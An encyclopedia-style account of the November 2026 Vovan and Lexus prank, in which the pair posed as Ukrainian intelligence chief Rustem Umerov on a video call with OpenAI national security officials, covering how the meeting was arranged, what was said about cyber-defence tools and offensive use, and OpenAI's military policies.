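# The Vovan and Lexus prank call to OpenAI's national security officials (November 2026)

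## The pranksters, the OpenAI officials and OpenAI's agreement with Ukraine

Vovan and Lexus, a Russian prank-calling duo, held a 17-minute video call in 2026 with three national security officials of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. They posed as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, and asked what the company's AI could do for Ukraine in its war with Russia. The news site The Intercept broke the story on 11 November 2026 in *Russian Pranksters Got Top OpenAI Officials to Open Up on Ukraine* (Biddle, 2026), which described a recording the pair had put online. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said in the article that the company had opened an investigation "weeks ago" and had concluded, after working with "the relevant authorities", that the call was a prank.

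Security specialists would class the call as social engineering, which means getting information or access by deceiving people rather than breaking into machines. An impersonator's pretext is the false identity and the stated reason for calling. A pretext is more believable when more of it is true, and much of this one was. Umerov is a prominent official who ran the intelligence service, and OpenAI had dealings with his government over cyber defence, which one of the three officials on the call handled in person.

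### The callers and the man they impersonated

*OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026) identifies Vovan as Vladimir Kuznetsov and Lexus as Alexei Stolyarov. Kuznetsov became known in late 2011 for a prank call to the head of Russia's election commission, and the two have worked together since 2014. They have deceived numerous politicians and celebrities, many of them critics of Moscow, and they deny the recurring accusation that they work for the Russian state.

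Umerov has held three of Ukraine's most senior security posts. He was defence minister from September 2023 until July 2025, when President Volodymyr Zelensky made him secretary of the National Security and Defence Council, which coordinates security policy under the president. On 3 August 2026 Zelensky appointed him head of the Foreign Intelligence Service and replaced him at the council with the former interior minister Ihor Klymenko, according to the presidential decrees reported in Xinhua's *Ukraine appoints new security, foreign intelligence chiefs* (2026).

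Accounts of the prank differ on Umerov's title. Biddle calls him head of the Foreign Intelligence Service, while at least one Russian report calls him secretary of the National Security and Defence Council. Biddle is right. The pranksters used the intelligence title when they described the call to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in an interview summarised in Life.ru's *Украинский чиновник помог Вовану и Лексусу разыграть руководство OpenAI* (2026). The dates also support this, because the older title would have been current only if the call took place more than fourteen weeks before The Intercept's story, and OpenAI spoke on 11 November of an investigation that had begun "weeks" earlier. The Russian report most likely used the title of a post that Umerov had left in the summer.

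When Zelensky announced Umerov's appointment as foreign intelligence chief in a speech to ambassadors, he said Umerov would also coordinate new agreements on drone technology with countries in the Middle East and elsewhere, according to 24 Канал's *Умеров официально стал главой Службы внешней разведки Украины* (2026). It was therefore plausible that Umerov, three months or less into the job, would call a software company about military technology, although such a call from a foreign intelligence chief would look odd in many countries.

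### The three OpenAI officials

According to Biddle, the three OpenAI officials on the call are among the company's highest-ranking military and national security staff. Two of them joined the company from senior posts at the Pentagon.

Sasha Baker is OpenAI's head of national security policy. Perry World House's *Sasha Baker*, a biography from the University of Pennsylvania institute where she was a visiting fellow in 2024–25, describes her earlier career. She was deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and national security adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, and in 2021–22 she ran strategic planning at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. She then became deputy under secretary of defense for policy, the second-ranking post in the Pentagon office that draws up the department's policy and plans. She was sworn in on 14 February 2022, according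 to a photograph caption by Chase (2022) in *DA&M Donley swears-in DUSD(P) Baker*. She later ran the office as acting under secretary, and in March 2024 the Pentagon announced that she would leave by the end of April, according to a notice in MeriTalk's *Sasha Baker*.

Baker's job at OpenAI includes meeting foreign governments, so a video call with a senior Ukrainian would not have been unusual for her. On 18 May 2026 she was in South Korea to demonstrate the company's newest cybersecurity models to several ministries, including those for science, foreign affairs and the interior, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI CSO says GTAC broader than Anthropic's Glasswing*.

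Caroline Zier leads strategic initiatives at OpenAI and is a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She spent more than fifteen years at the Department of Defense, according to her Atlantic Council biography, *Caroline Zier*. From 2021 to 2023 she advised the defense secretary on policy and national security as a senior adviser and special assistant. In her last post there, as deputy chief of staff to Secretary Lloyd Austin, she helped manage his executive staff and advised him on all the department's business.

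Ben Crampton leads OpenAI's national security work in Europe, so Crampton's remit includes Ukraine. Less is on the public record about Crampton than about Baker and Zier. Biddle mentions earlier work in the European Union and the United Nations without naming any posts, and links to a LinkedIn profile for Crampton but to official Pentagon biographies for Baker and Zier.

Umerov, the man the two Americans thought they were meeting, became Austin's Ukrainian counterpart in September 2023, while Baker was still at the Pentagon and Zier was on Austin's staff. Both would have known who he was. This probably helped the callers, since a person can know who an official is without knowing his face and voice well enough to catch an impostor.

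### The Daybreak agreement of September 2026

OpenAI's public dealings with Ukraine concerned Daybreak, its programme that gives approved defenders AI tools for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes a service open only to defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI has verified, with about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces and two tiers, Daybreak Blue for common tasks and Daybreak Red for more sensitive ones.

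On 23 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to offer the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak "to support the cyber defense of civilian infrastructure". Baker made the announcement with Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, while the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. From that day, OpenAI's website publicly showed who at the company dealt with Ukraine and on what subject.

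According to Stan (2026), in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, the tools help defenders review older software and investigate suspicious activity, then confirm that suspected vulnerabilities are real, and finally test the fixes. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids*, reported that Kushneruk gave a longer list at the launch event. Ukraine wanted to automate parts of its incident response, sort threats by urgency, keep an inventory of its systems and analyse code. The main attraction was speed, because staff who respond to an attack have to read thousands of log entries to find the few that matter. Kushneruk said that AI would let them do this faster without replacing them.

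Ukraine clearly needs help with cyber defence. Kushneruk recalled that hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, shut down the country's power grid in 2015, and that a decade later the trains kept running after an attack on the railway's computer systems. OpenAI cited the nearly 6,000 incidents handled in 2025 by CERT-UA, Ukraine's national team for responding to cyber incidents, including attacks on hospital systems, the energy sector and telecommunications. Some reports described these as 6,000 cyberattacks on Ukraine. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026) points out that CERT-UA's figure covers only recorded incidents against state bodies and critical facilities, so the number of attempted attacks on the whole country must be higher.

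Ukraine pays nothing for the access, which includes the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a BBC report that Stan and InternetUA both repeat. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, also from September 2026, sets out a global commitment of $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships in the United States and abroad. Johnson writes that OpenAI pledged more than $1 billion in subsidised tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use of their models, to support the Ukrainian initiative, but this is probably a misreading of the global commitment. Neither announcement gives Ukraine's share, if it has a fixed one.

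OpenAI had good reason to take a call from a senior Ukrainian official, because it faced competition there and wanted more partners like Ukraine. InternetUA reports that Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the BBC that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. MacColl added that large technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. Defenders in France, Germany and Poland already used OpenAI's cyber models, Stan writes, and Baker said at the launch that the company felt some urgency about reaching similar agreements with other governments, because attackers would soon have comparable tools.

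The word "civilian" limits the scope of the September agreement. That limit is easier to apply to institutions than to the technology, because a model that finds a hole in a power company's software can find the same hole for someone who wants to cut the power. OpenAI therefore also restricts what approved users may do. Its general conditions for government customers, under its Government Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, allow only lawful and authorised defensive work. They prohibit offensive operations, unauthorised access, malware, phishing, the theft of data or passwords, sabotage and attempts to knock services offline. Government bodies may not resell the access or pass it on to third parties. Ukraine's own contract may contain further conditions.

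The arrangement does not clearly cover the Foreign Intelligence Service, which is neither the partner ministry nor an operator of hospitals, power stations or telephone networks. The general conditions cover defensive work for an "approved government mission" or a "government environment", so an intelligence service could perhaps apply for help in protecting its own computers. The September announcement contained no commitment to the service. Neither document allows the tools to be used against Russia, so the real Umerov would have needed a new agreement with OpenAI for that.

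## How the callers obtained a meeting with OpenAI

Vovan and Lexus say they first deceived a senior Ukrainian official who worked in San Francisco, and that this official arranged the video call with OpenAI, believing he was helping Rustem Umerov. No published account names the official.

Nearly everything known about these arrangements comes from the two pranksters. Vovan spoke to The Intercept for its story of 11 November 2026, and a week later the pair gave RIA Novosti a longer version. They added further details in an interview with the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News), *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). The three versions agree on the main points, but this is weak confirmation because they all come from the same two people. The pair also had reasons to tell the story this way. Saying that a Ukrainian official made most of the arrangements embarrasses Kyiv, and they could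 have invented the unnamed go-between to hide someone else who supplied the contacts. None of the reports reproduces a message, an invitation or any other document from the preparations.

OpenAI has confirmed the prank but not how the callers arranged it. In a statement to Biddle, the company attributed the prank to "individuals with a history of targeting officials and other companies", but did not mention a go-between, a date or a platform. The Ukrainian Embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Biddle's request for comment, and none of the reports includes the go-between's account. The pranksters' story is still plausible, because three senior officials joined the call, and an email from a stranger would probably not have persuaded them to.

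### The first contact in San Francisco

The pranksters told RIA Novosti that they contacted the official and introduced themselves as Umerov. They have not said whether they phoned, emailed or used a messaging app, or what they first asked for. At this stage they needed little more than a name, a job title and a believable reason for getting in touch.

Nobody has explained what the official took as proof of the caller's identity, but the circumstances probably helped the callers. According to the pranksters, the official had been trying for some time to build contacts with OpenAI through the Ukrainian diaspora in California. He would have welcomed a powerful backer who wanted the same thing. Umerov was also new to his post, so an unfamiliar number or address would have been easy to excuse. Few officials would want to ask the head of an intelligence service to prove who he is.

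Yet the go-between was better placed than anyone at OpenAI to catch the deception. He worked for the same state as the real Umerov and could have asked Kyiv, through ordinary government channels, whether Umerov had really been in touch. Such a call-back check, which confirms a request through a number or address obtained independently of the person making it, would probably have ended the prank. No source says whether he tried any such check.

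### The introduction to OpenAI

Vovan told The Intercept that the go-between, once convinced, offered to set up a meeting with OpenAI, according to Wilkins. The callers may never have had to ask for one, since they told 红星新闻 that the go-between had practically done the job for them.

The pranksters told RIA Novosti that the go-between was already in contact with Sasha Baker, who by their account had kept close ties with Ukraine since her years at the Pentagon. They also said he wanted Umerov to persuade the company's leaders to offer Ukraine more than standard civilian technology, namely frontier models (the most advanced ones) and AI for military use. If they are right, he had a reason to hope that the approach was genuine, because it would bring in an influential figure to argue for something he already supported.

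According to this account, someone Baker knew sent OpenAI a request on behalf of a person she had good reason to meet. Neither the wording of the introduction nor the company's reply is public. OpenAI's main evidence that the request was genuine was the go-between himself. He was a real official with a real interest in the company's technology, so any check on him would have found nothing wrong.

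Asking him whether this was really Umerov would not have exposed the prank, because he believed it was. OpenAI could have asked others, including the Ministry of Digital Transformation, its partner in the Daybreak agreement. Wilkins and 红星新闻 both report that, during the call, the officials mentioned a colleague in Washington who had worked with a team in Ukraine's defence ministry. Umerov used to run that ministry, so this colleague could probably have found somebody who knew how to reach him. Baker and Caroline Zier might also have used their old Pentagon contacts. OpenAI has not said whether anyone tried one of these routes before the call.

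### The weeks of preparation

The pranksters told RIA Novosti that the arrangements took several weeks, but Vovan told The Intercept that the meeting was simple to arrange. Both could be true, because much of that time may have been spent finding a time when several busy people were free. The pranksters have not given a day-by-day account.

The callers have described one document from this period. According to 红星新闻, the go-between forwarded a briefing in Ukrainian to his supposed superior before the meeting, with a title about introducing frontier AI models for Ukraine's defence. Officials routinely receive such papers before a meeting. An impostor could have learned from it what Ukraine wanted from OpenAI and how a Ukrainian official would put the request. Only the title is public. If the briefing contained anything confidential, the prank had already exposed it to the callers before they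 spoke to OpenAI's staff.

The briefing was also a missed chance to discover the fraud. The go-between must have sent it to an address or account that the callers controlled. If he had sent it to the Foreign Intelligence Service through official channels, Umerov's real staff would have received papers for a meeting they knew nothing about.

The pranksters told 红星新闻 that Ben Crampton sent them a link to a Google video meeting once the arrangements were settled. They have not explained how the matter passed from Baker, the go-between's contact, to Crampton. Crampton's remit includes Ukraine, so the handover was not odd. But it may have removed another chance to question the visitor's identity, since Crampton would have had less reason to ask who he was if Baker had already agreed to meet him.

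OpenAI's invitation also reversed the usual pattern of online fraud. Companies train staff to distrust links and attachments from outsiders, but this training would not have helped here because the company supplied the link and the callers only had to click on it. The address to which Crampton sent the invitation could have given the callers away, since they would have found it hard to get one on a Ukrainian government domain, and a private address should have prompted a question. No source gives the address or specifies whether the invitation went directly to the callers or through the go-between.

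### The call and the missing picture

A reporter for 红星新闻 watched the recording and described three video tiles, each with a name label. Crampton sat outdoors in front of red leaves and a flowering shrub, Zier in front of a beige wall and Baker in front of a brick one. The supposed Umerov kept his camera off throughout.

A remark by Zier is better evidence than the three tiles that the caller's camera was off. In the outlet's Chinese translation, she said that she was glad to hear his voice again, although she could not see him. The tiles alone would not prove it, because a person who records a video meeting can hide his own picture. So at least one of the officials noticed the missing picture, and the meeting went on. People switch off their cameras for innocent reasons, such as a poor connection, and an intelligence chief might have others. The reports do not mention whether the caller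 gave an excuse. The officials could have asked him to turn the camera on, and a refusal would have given them a reason to stop and check.

Zier's word "again" is harder to interpret. She may have remembered Umerov from her Pentagon years, in which case she had heard the real man and still accepted the impostor's voice. Or she may have spoken to the impostor earlier, during the weeks of preparation, which would mean OpenAI had one more opportunity to check his identity than the pranksters have described. The word may also have been a courtesy or a translation error.

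No source says whether the callers used a voice clone, meaning synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. It is plausible, since razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* reports that the pair used one in May 2026 to deceive a Lithuanian presidential adviser who knew Umerov personally. The pranksters boasted to RIA Novosti that OpenAI had proved vulnerable to one of the oldest human technologies, the ability to pose convincingly as somebody else. The boast might suggest plain acting, but they did not say in it how they had produced the voice. With the camera off, the officials could judge the caller's identity only by the voice, the name label and the conversation.

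The date of the call is also unknown. If the callers used Umerov's intelligence title from the start, as they told RIA Novosti, they first made contact no earlier than his appointment on 3 August. Several weeks of preparation would then put the call in late August at the earliest. It cannot have been much later than the end of October, because OpenAI's investigation was already weeks old on 11 November. The most likely period is from late September to late October, because the Russian news site Vesti quoted the pranksters, when the recording came out, as saying that Ukraine already had access to OpenAI's cyber-defence technology. The company had announced that access on 23 September. This evidence is not conclusive, since Ukrainian teams may have started work before the announcement.

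### Why the introduction worked

If the pranksters' account is true, OpenAI had good reason to trust the go-between but almost no grounds of its own for believing that the man he introduced was who he said he was. It relied on the go-between, who had not verified the man's identity either.

The deception was harder to detect because the go-between sincerely believed that he had been dealing with Umerov. He could answer every question honestly and still mislead OpenAI, whereas an accomplice would have had to lie and might have hesitated or contradicted himself. But the go-between's belief was based on what the callers had told him, so it was not further evidence that they were genuine.

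The number of people involved may have made the meeting seem more carefully checked than it was. By the time it began, a Ukrainian official had vouched for the guest, a senior OpenAI employee had sent him an invitation, and two more had set aside time to meet him. All of this depended on the first contact in San Francisco. OpenAI's staff could reasonably have assumed that a Ukrainian official would know whether he was talking to the head of his own country's foreign intelligence service. The official, in turn, may have been reassured that an AI company with its own security staff had agreed to the meeting.

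The pranksters told 红星新闻 that a politician or a large company is generally easier to reach than a world-famous musician or film star. Stars have managers and agents around them, they said, and a caller may not even know whom to ask. Politicians and officials tend to agree more readily to an online meeting when an intermediary has set it up. The go-between in San Francisco wanted the meeting to happen, unlike an agent, whose job includes turning people away.

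It was reasonable for OpenAI to consider the introduction, because diplomats and companies rely on mutual contacts to meet people. The go-between was a good source on what Ukraine wanted from OpenAI and why a meeting might be worthwhile, but he could not reliably identify the man who had contacted him as Umerov unless he had confirmed it with Umerov's office. OpenAI could have found out whether he had done so by asking him how he knew.

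## What was said in the 17-minute call

The supposed Umerov asked whether OpenAI would sell Ukraine AI for offensive use. Ben Crampton replied that the company wanted a close relationship with Ukraine, but that many people were reluctant to go that far. None of the published quotations contains an offer of offensive tools. The officials spoke more freely about cyber defence, on which OpenAI already had an agreement with Kyiv. They also talked about language models, medical technology, President Donald Trump's quarrel with Zelensky, and Elon Musk.

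The participants covered at least a dozen subjects in 17 minutes, an average of less than a minute and a half each, so they cannot have discussed most of them in much detail.

### The recording and the written versions

It is not known whether the published recording is complete. Its length matches the 17 minutes Biddle gives for the conversation, but the pranksters controlled the file and could have shortened it. The beginning has probably survived, because Zier's remark about hearing Umerov's voice again sounds like a greeting. A cut in the middle would matter more, because it could make an official appear to be answering a question that nobody had asked. There is no public evidence of such editing, and in his statement to The Intercept, OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the quotations.

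Biddle's quotations are the most reliable, because he took the officials' English from the recording, but they cover only part of the conversation. Wilkins also quotes the call in English, but some of his wording seems to have been translated into Russian and back.

Most of the detail about cyber tools and future projects comes from two articles that Life.ru, a Russian news site, published within minutes of each other on 11 November: *От защиты к испытаниям на взлом* (2026) and *Вован и Лексус узнали о планах OpenAI расширить сотрудничество с Украиной* (2026). Both attribute their main quotations to the pranksters' team, which therefore probably chose these passages and may also have translated them. Both articles also give Umerov the title he had lost in August.

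Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcaster, published its own account, *Пранкеры Вован и Лексус выяснили, какую помощь OpenAI готовит Украине* (2026), an hour and a half later. Its list of possible joint projects matches Life.ru's almost word for word, so the two outlets probably worked from the same material and their agreement adds little evidence. *Пранк над OpenAI* (2026), on the Ukrainian site kv.com.ua, is a short Russian-language summary that appears to follow Biddle's article. It is useful as a rough check on the Russian outlets, though it has mistakes of its own.

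These accounts mostly quote the officials and only paraphrase the callers, so it is often unclear whether an official raised a subject or was responding to a suggestion.

### Offensive use

According to Biddle, the callers raised the subject of selling offensive military AI services to Ukraine, and Crampton answered that the company wanted "as deep a relationship as we possibly can" with the country. He added that it might not be possible "to get to where we want to be straight away". Both quotations come from the English recording.

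The first phrase is a courtesy that almost any supplier might offer a friendly government. The second is harder to interpret, because "where we want to be" could refer to a deep relationship in general or to the offensive services the caller had just asked about. "Straight away" suggests that Crampton thought the obstacle might be temporary, but people also talk like this to turn down an important guest without offending him.

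Crampton then described the obstacle, and the versions differ on how large it was:

- Biddle quotes "a general reluctance on the part of many people".
- Wilkins quotes Crampton as saying that many leaders at OpenAI "would not want our technologies to be used in offensive military operations".
- Vesti reports, without quoting him, that not all of OpenAI's leaders supported such use.

If "not all" leaders supported offensive use, most of them still might have, whereas a general reluctance among many people suggests much wider resistance. Biddle's wording deserves the most weight, and Wilkins's is compatible with it. Vesti's paraphrase makes OpenAI sound more willing to do offensive work than either English version does.

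The wording of Crampton's next remark is less certain. Wilkins quotes him as saying that "our task is to explain" how, in some circumstances, the boundary between offence and defence "can be quite conditional". This is odd English, since most speakers would call such a line blurred or unclear. Vesti's report has the Russian word *условной*, which can mean "conditional" but can also mean notional or a matter of convention. The second meaning fits much better. Vesti published its version two days before Wilkins's article.

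The most likely explanation is that someone translated Crampton's words into Russian and someone else translated them back. This would also explain why Wilkins's sentence about the company's leaders differs from the "general reluctance" in Biddle's article, if both come from the same part of the call. But Wilkins presents the words as heard on the recording, and Crampton may have used an unusual adjective. The general meaning is probably right, because in both versions he thought offence and defence could be hard to separate.

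That is a reasonable view in cyber security. Defenders might protect a hospital's computers by breaking into the rented server that hackers are using to attack them. The published excerpts don't include an example from Crampton, so he may have had such cases in mind, or he may have been thinking of conventional warfare, where an army can defend a city by destroying the launchers that fire on it.

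The words "our task is to explain" matter more than the adjective. Wilkins takes them to mean that OpenAI's national security staff are there partly to ease executives' reservations about military AI. If Crampton did say this, he was telling a foreign official that his team argued inside the company for a more flexible view of offensive work. He could also have meant something milder, such as that leaders without government experience sometimes reject defensive projects because they sound aggressive. Vesti's report includes the remark about the line but doesn't mention a task of explaining it. The interpretation depends heavily on the exact English wording, and Wilkins's version is not a safe basis for a strong conclusion.

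Crampton made no promise on offensive use in the published excerpts. He said he wanted closer relations, and in the same answer he warned the caller that there was resistance.

### Daybreak and hardware keys

According to Life.ru, Crampton said that Ukrainian specialists had already used Daybreak Blue, the tier for common tasks, to find vulnerabilities, check fixes and deal with the effects of cyberattacks. kv.com.ua also mentions its use to find vulnerabilities, so this part of the account is fairly secure, though the full list of uses comes from the Russian report.

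The remark went a little further than OpenAI's September announcement because Crampton spoke of teams that had already started using the tools. In the published excerpts, he did not name the teams or the systems they were protecting.

The possible next step was Daybreak Red. Life.ru quotes Crampton, in Russian, as calling it a more advanced version of the model that allows more "aggressive" testing of a user's own systems. He mentioned penetration testing and red-team exercises. In penetration testing, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an enemy does. They look for a flaw, use it to get in, see how far an intruder could go, and report what needs fixing. In a red-team exercise, a group plays a particular enemy and tries to reach a goal, such as control of a power company's network, often without warning the staff who are supposed to stop them.

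The phrase "own systems" shows that Crampton was describing a defensive use. Banks, hospitals and government agencies routinely pay people to try to break into their systems. Without the phrase, "aggressive testing" could sound like a euphemism for hacking someone else. Life.ru's headline, which translates roughly as "From defence to break-in tests", encourages this misunderstanding by presenting the tests as a move away from defence.

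It is less clear how firm the plan was. Life.ru writes only that Daybreak Red could become the next stage, while Vesti quotes the pranksters as saying that OpenAI was already preparing to provide more advanced models. Life.ru's weaker version is more believable, because an outlet relying on the pranksters' material had no obvious reason to play down what they had found. On this evidence, Crampton mentioned a possibility and may not have promised access.

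Zier spoke about how to protect the tools from Russian intruders and, according to Life.ru, mentioned hardware keys and other physical security measures. A hardware key is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone when logging in, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. "That would make it much harder for the Russians to compromise the model," Zier said (translated from Life.ru's Russian).

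Life.ru presents this as a possible measure, and Zier's use of "would" also suggests that it was hypothetical, so the remark does not show that Ukrainian users already had such keys. The phrase "compromise the model" may be imprecise, since a hardware key protects a user's account but would not stop someone from reaching the model by breaking into the company's servers another way. Zier may have put it more precisely in English.

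The pranksters also told Life.ru that the officials were willing to bring in other Ukrainian state bodies responsible for computer networks and critical infrastructure. The article neither quotes this offer nor names the speaker. Such an offer would modestly extend the September agreement. Giving the armed forces access would be a much bigger change, and Life.ru does not report that anyone offered it.

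### Contacts with the Pentagon and Ukraine's defence ministry

Wilkins reports that the OpenAI staff referred to continuing talks with the US Department of Defense about supplying Ukraine with AI tools. This may be one of the most important disclosures in the call, but it is poorly documented. Wilkins gives no quotation and does not name the official who mentioned the talks or describe the tools. Neither Vesti nor kv.com.ua reports the remark, although a Russian state outlet would have had good reason to publicise American military involvement.

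Even if Wilkins's account is right, the talks could have been about several things. OpenAI might have wanted the American government's approval before giving advanced tools to a foreign state. An American company would be expected to consult Washington about that. The Pentagon might also have been considering whether to pay for the tools. Talks would show that the idea had gone beyond casual conversation, but not that anyone had agreed to supply Ukraine's armed forces.

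There is better evidence for what Crampton said about Ukraine's defence ministry. Wilkins quotes Crampton as saying that OpenAI's contact with the ministry was "primarily through a colleague of ours based in Washington" who had previously worked with its "Delta team". The wording sounds like natural spoken English, and Life.ru reports the same information in Russian.

Delta is the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system. It combines information from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a shared digital map, showing commanders and troops where enemy and friendly forces are. Crampton was almost certainly referring to the people who develop or run this software. Neither Life.ru nor kv.com.ua explains the name, and kv.com.ua calls Delta a unit of the ministry, which could make it sound like a group of soldiers. The kv.com.ua article also describes the Washington colleague as an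 "American partner", although Crampton was talking about someone who worked for OpenAI.

The colleague's past work shows that OpenAI could reach the ministry through someone familiar with Ukrainian military software, in addition to having a public partnership with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. It does not show that OpenAI had supplied AI for Delta, since people who have worked with a foreign ministry often keep their contacts there when they change jobs.

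According to Life.ru, Baker then said she was willing to discuss the defence ministry's needs in more detail and described the partnership as relatively new. The Russian text does not make clear whether she meant the contacts with the ministry or OpenAI's work with Ukraine as a whole. Vesti also reports her willingness to talk, but it quotes the pranksters as saying that OpenAI was in talks to expand its cooperation with the ministry. This is a stronger claim than Life.ru's, since offering to discuss the ministry's needs commits a company to very little.

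### Language models, medicine and the "pilot project"

Baker seems to have seen cyber defence as a first step toward a larger relationship. Life.ru quotes her, in Russian, as saying that it would be a kind of "pilot project" and show what forms of deeper partnership the two sides could build later. The phrase suggests that she hoped for further work but did not regard it as settled.

She named two possible areas, according to Life.ru. One was the performance of OpenAI's language models in Ukrainian. Such models learn mainly from written text, and much less of it exists in Ukrainian than in English, so a model may answer less accurately or use unnatural phrases. The government could perhaps help by supplying documents or checking the model's answers. The other area was joint development of medical technology. Life.ru does not specify whether this meant treatment for wounded soldiers, ordinary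 hospital care or something else.

Both ideas are civilian, or at least could be. The Russian reports describe them as subjects for future cooperation and give no budget or timetable. It is unclear who thought of them first, since Life.ru attributes the list to Baker, while Vesti writes only that the participants discussed it.

The participants also considered working more closely with Ukrainian state institutions, including the president's office. Life.ru does not report who suggested this. A prankster posing as a close associate of Zelensky could easily have raised the idea, but so could an OpenAI official who wanted support at the top of the government.

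Zier was more specific and suggested that the Ukrainians share their practical experience with OpenAI's tools, possibly at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders, military officials and security specialists. Ukraine could have shown other governments how it used AI to defend itself, and OpenAI would have had a customer with wartime experience to recommend its products. Life.ru does not report that she offered them a place on the programme.

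### Trump and Zelensky, Musk and Starlink

According to Vesti, the callers also asked whether the conflict between Trump and Zelensky could affect support for Ukraine. Baker called the situation regrettable and assured them that a large part of the American government and of OpenAI's staff "strongly supports" Ukraine.

kv.com.ua reports this answer differently. In its version, Baker said that most Americans and OpenAI researchers supported Ukraine, and expressed regret over what Trump had said about Zelensky. The difference is important. A remark about the American public would be a fairly ordinary reassurance, whereas a remark about the government could imply that many officials disagreed with their president. Neither outlet gives the full English sentence. kv.com.ua probably relied on an English-language article, which is a point in its favour, but its other mistakes make it an uncertain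 guide.

In both versions, Baker was reassuring and regretted the quarrel. She gave an opinion about how other people felt. Neither outlet reports that she promised American support would continue, and she was in no position to promise it.

The conversation about Musk concerned Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Ukrainian forces depend on it for communications. Vesti writes that Baker was responding to complaints about Musk and problems with the service. It links the word "complaints" to an earlier article about Zelensky's objections to limits on Ukraine's military use of Starlink, which suggests the callers were referring to those objections. Vesti does not give their exact question.

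Baker replied that Musk was, "to put it mildly", unsympathetic towards the head of OpenAI, and that the company therefore felt it was "in the same boat" as Ukraine. The quotations are translated from Vesti's Russian. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had already fallen out publicly with its chief executive, Sam Altman, but the comment was still unguarded for a senior employee speaking to someone she believed was a foreign intelligence chief. She offered sympathy, but Vesti does not report any offer to help with Starlink.

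### The claim that OpenAI wants to expand offensive AI

The Intercept's search and social media description of Biddle's article contains the strongest claim about the call, that the officials told the supposed Ukrainian "they want to expand their offensive military AI". The article's headline says only that Russian pranksters fooled OpenAI. In the body, Biddle writes more cautiously that the participants discussed military support, including the possibility of providing offensive capabilities.

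The best evidence for the claim is Crampton's answer about a deep relationship. Asked about offensive services, he said that getting to where "we want to be" might take time. A listener could reasonably conclude that he hoped to provide such services eventually. The remark about explaining the unclear line between offence and defence would strengthen that conclusion, if Wilkins has reported it accurately.

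But the claim goes further than Crampton's words. He said that OpenAI wanted a deeper relationship with Ukraine, which could grow in many ways without offensive work. The word "expand" also implies that the company already had offensive military AI, but none of the quotations about Ukraine establishes this, and the uses of Daybreak that he described were defensive. He told the caller about the reluctance over offensive use too, so the wish cannot simply be attributed to the whole company. The claim refers to "officials", although all the published remarks on offensive use are Crampton's. Baker's offer to discuss the defence ministry's needs could have led to offensive work, but she did not mention such work in the published excerpts.

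Crampton showed interest in closer military cooperation and left open the possibility of offensive use, but warned that others at OpenAI were reluctant. Notably, he apparently did not end the discussion by saying that the company did not provide AI for attacks.

Other outlets moved further from the recorded words. On 11 November Vesti reported that OpenAI intended to expand its cooperation with Ukraine in artificial intelligence. A week later it wrote in *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как разыграли руководство OpenAI* (2026) that the call had revealed plans to expand *military* cooperation, citing the pranksters' interview with RIA Novosti. kv.com.ua reported that the participants had discussed supplying weapons for offensive operations. The published quotations are about software, and none mentions delivering weapons.

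## What OpenAI's military policies and contracts allow

OpenAI's published rules leave room for offensive military work, but not with the tools Ukraine had received. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not "categorically exclude" offensive military operations. Its Daybreak terms let users test only systems that they own, run or have explicit permission to test.

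### From a military ban to classified systems

OpenAI's usage policies, which every customer accepts, prohibited "military and warfare" uses until the company removed those words on 10 January 2024. The changelog entry for that date in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mentions only clearer wording and more guidance on particular services. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, the company wanted to be able to discuss cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure. Sumability also reports that OpenAI removed the ban on weapons development. If it did, it later restored the ban, because the policies prohibited weapons in July 2026 and still do.

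OpenAI then received a defence contract in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* puts it at up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for other AI laboratories. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend, so OpenAI may have earned much less.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon to deploy its models on classified systems. It announced the deal the next day and published amendments on 2 March. The news broke hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, a rival AI company, had collapsed, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Anthropic had insisted on contractual guarantees that its models would not be used for surveillance of Americans or in autonomous lethal weapons.

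Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that on 31 August the Pentagon added an OpenAI product for unclassified work to its list of approved AI tools after months of security testing. A week later Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described records that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. They showed that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", one that would seldom decline a request. The request does not show what OpenAI delivered, and the company had said in February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI also had close military ties.

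This expansion continued after the prank. A week after The Intercept's story about the call, Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month.

### The limits in the Pentagon agreement

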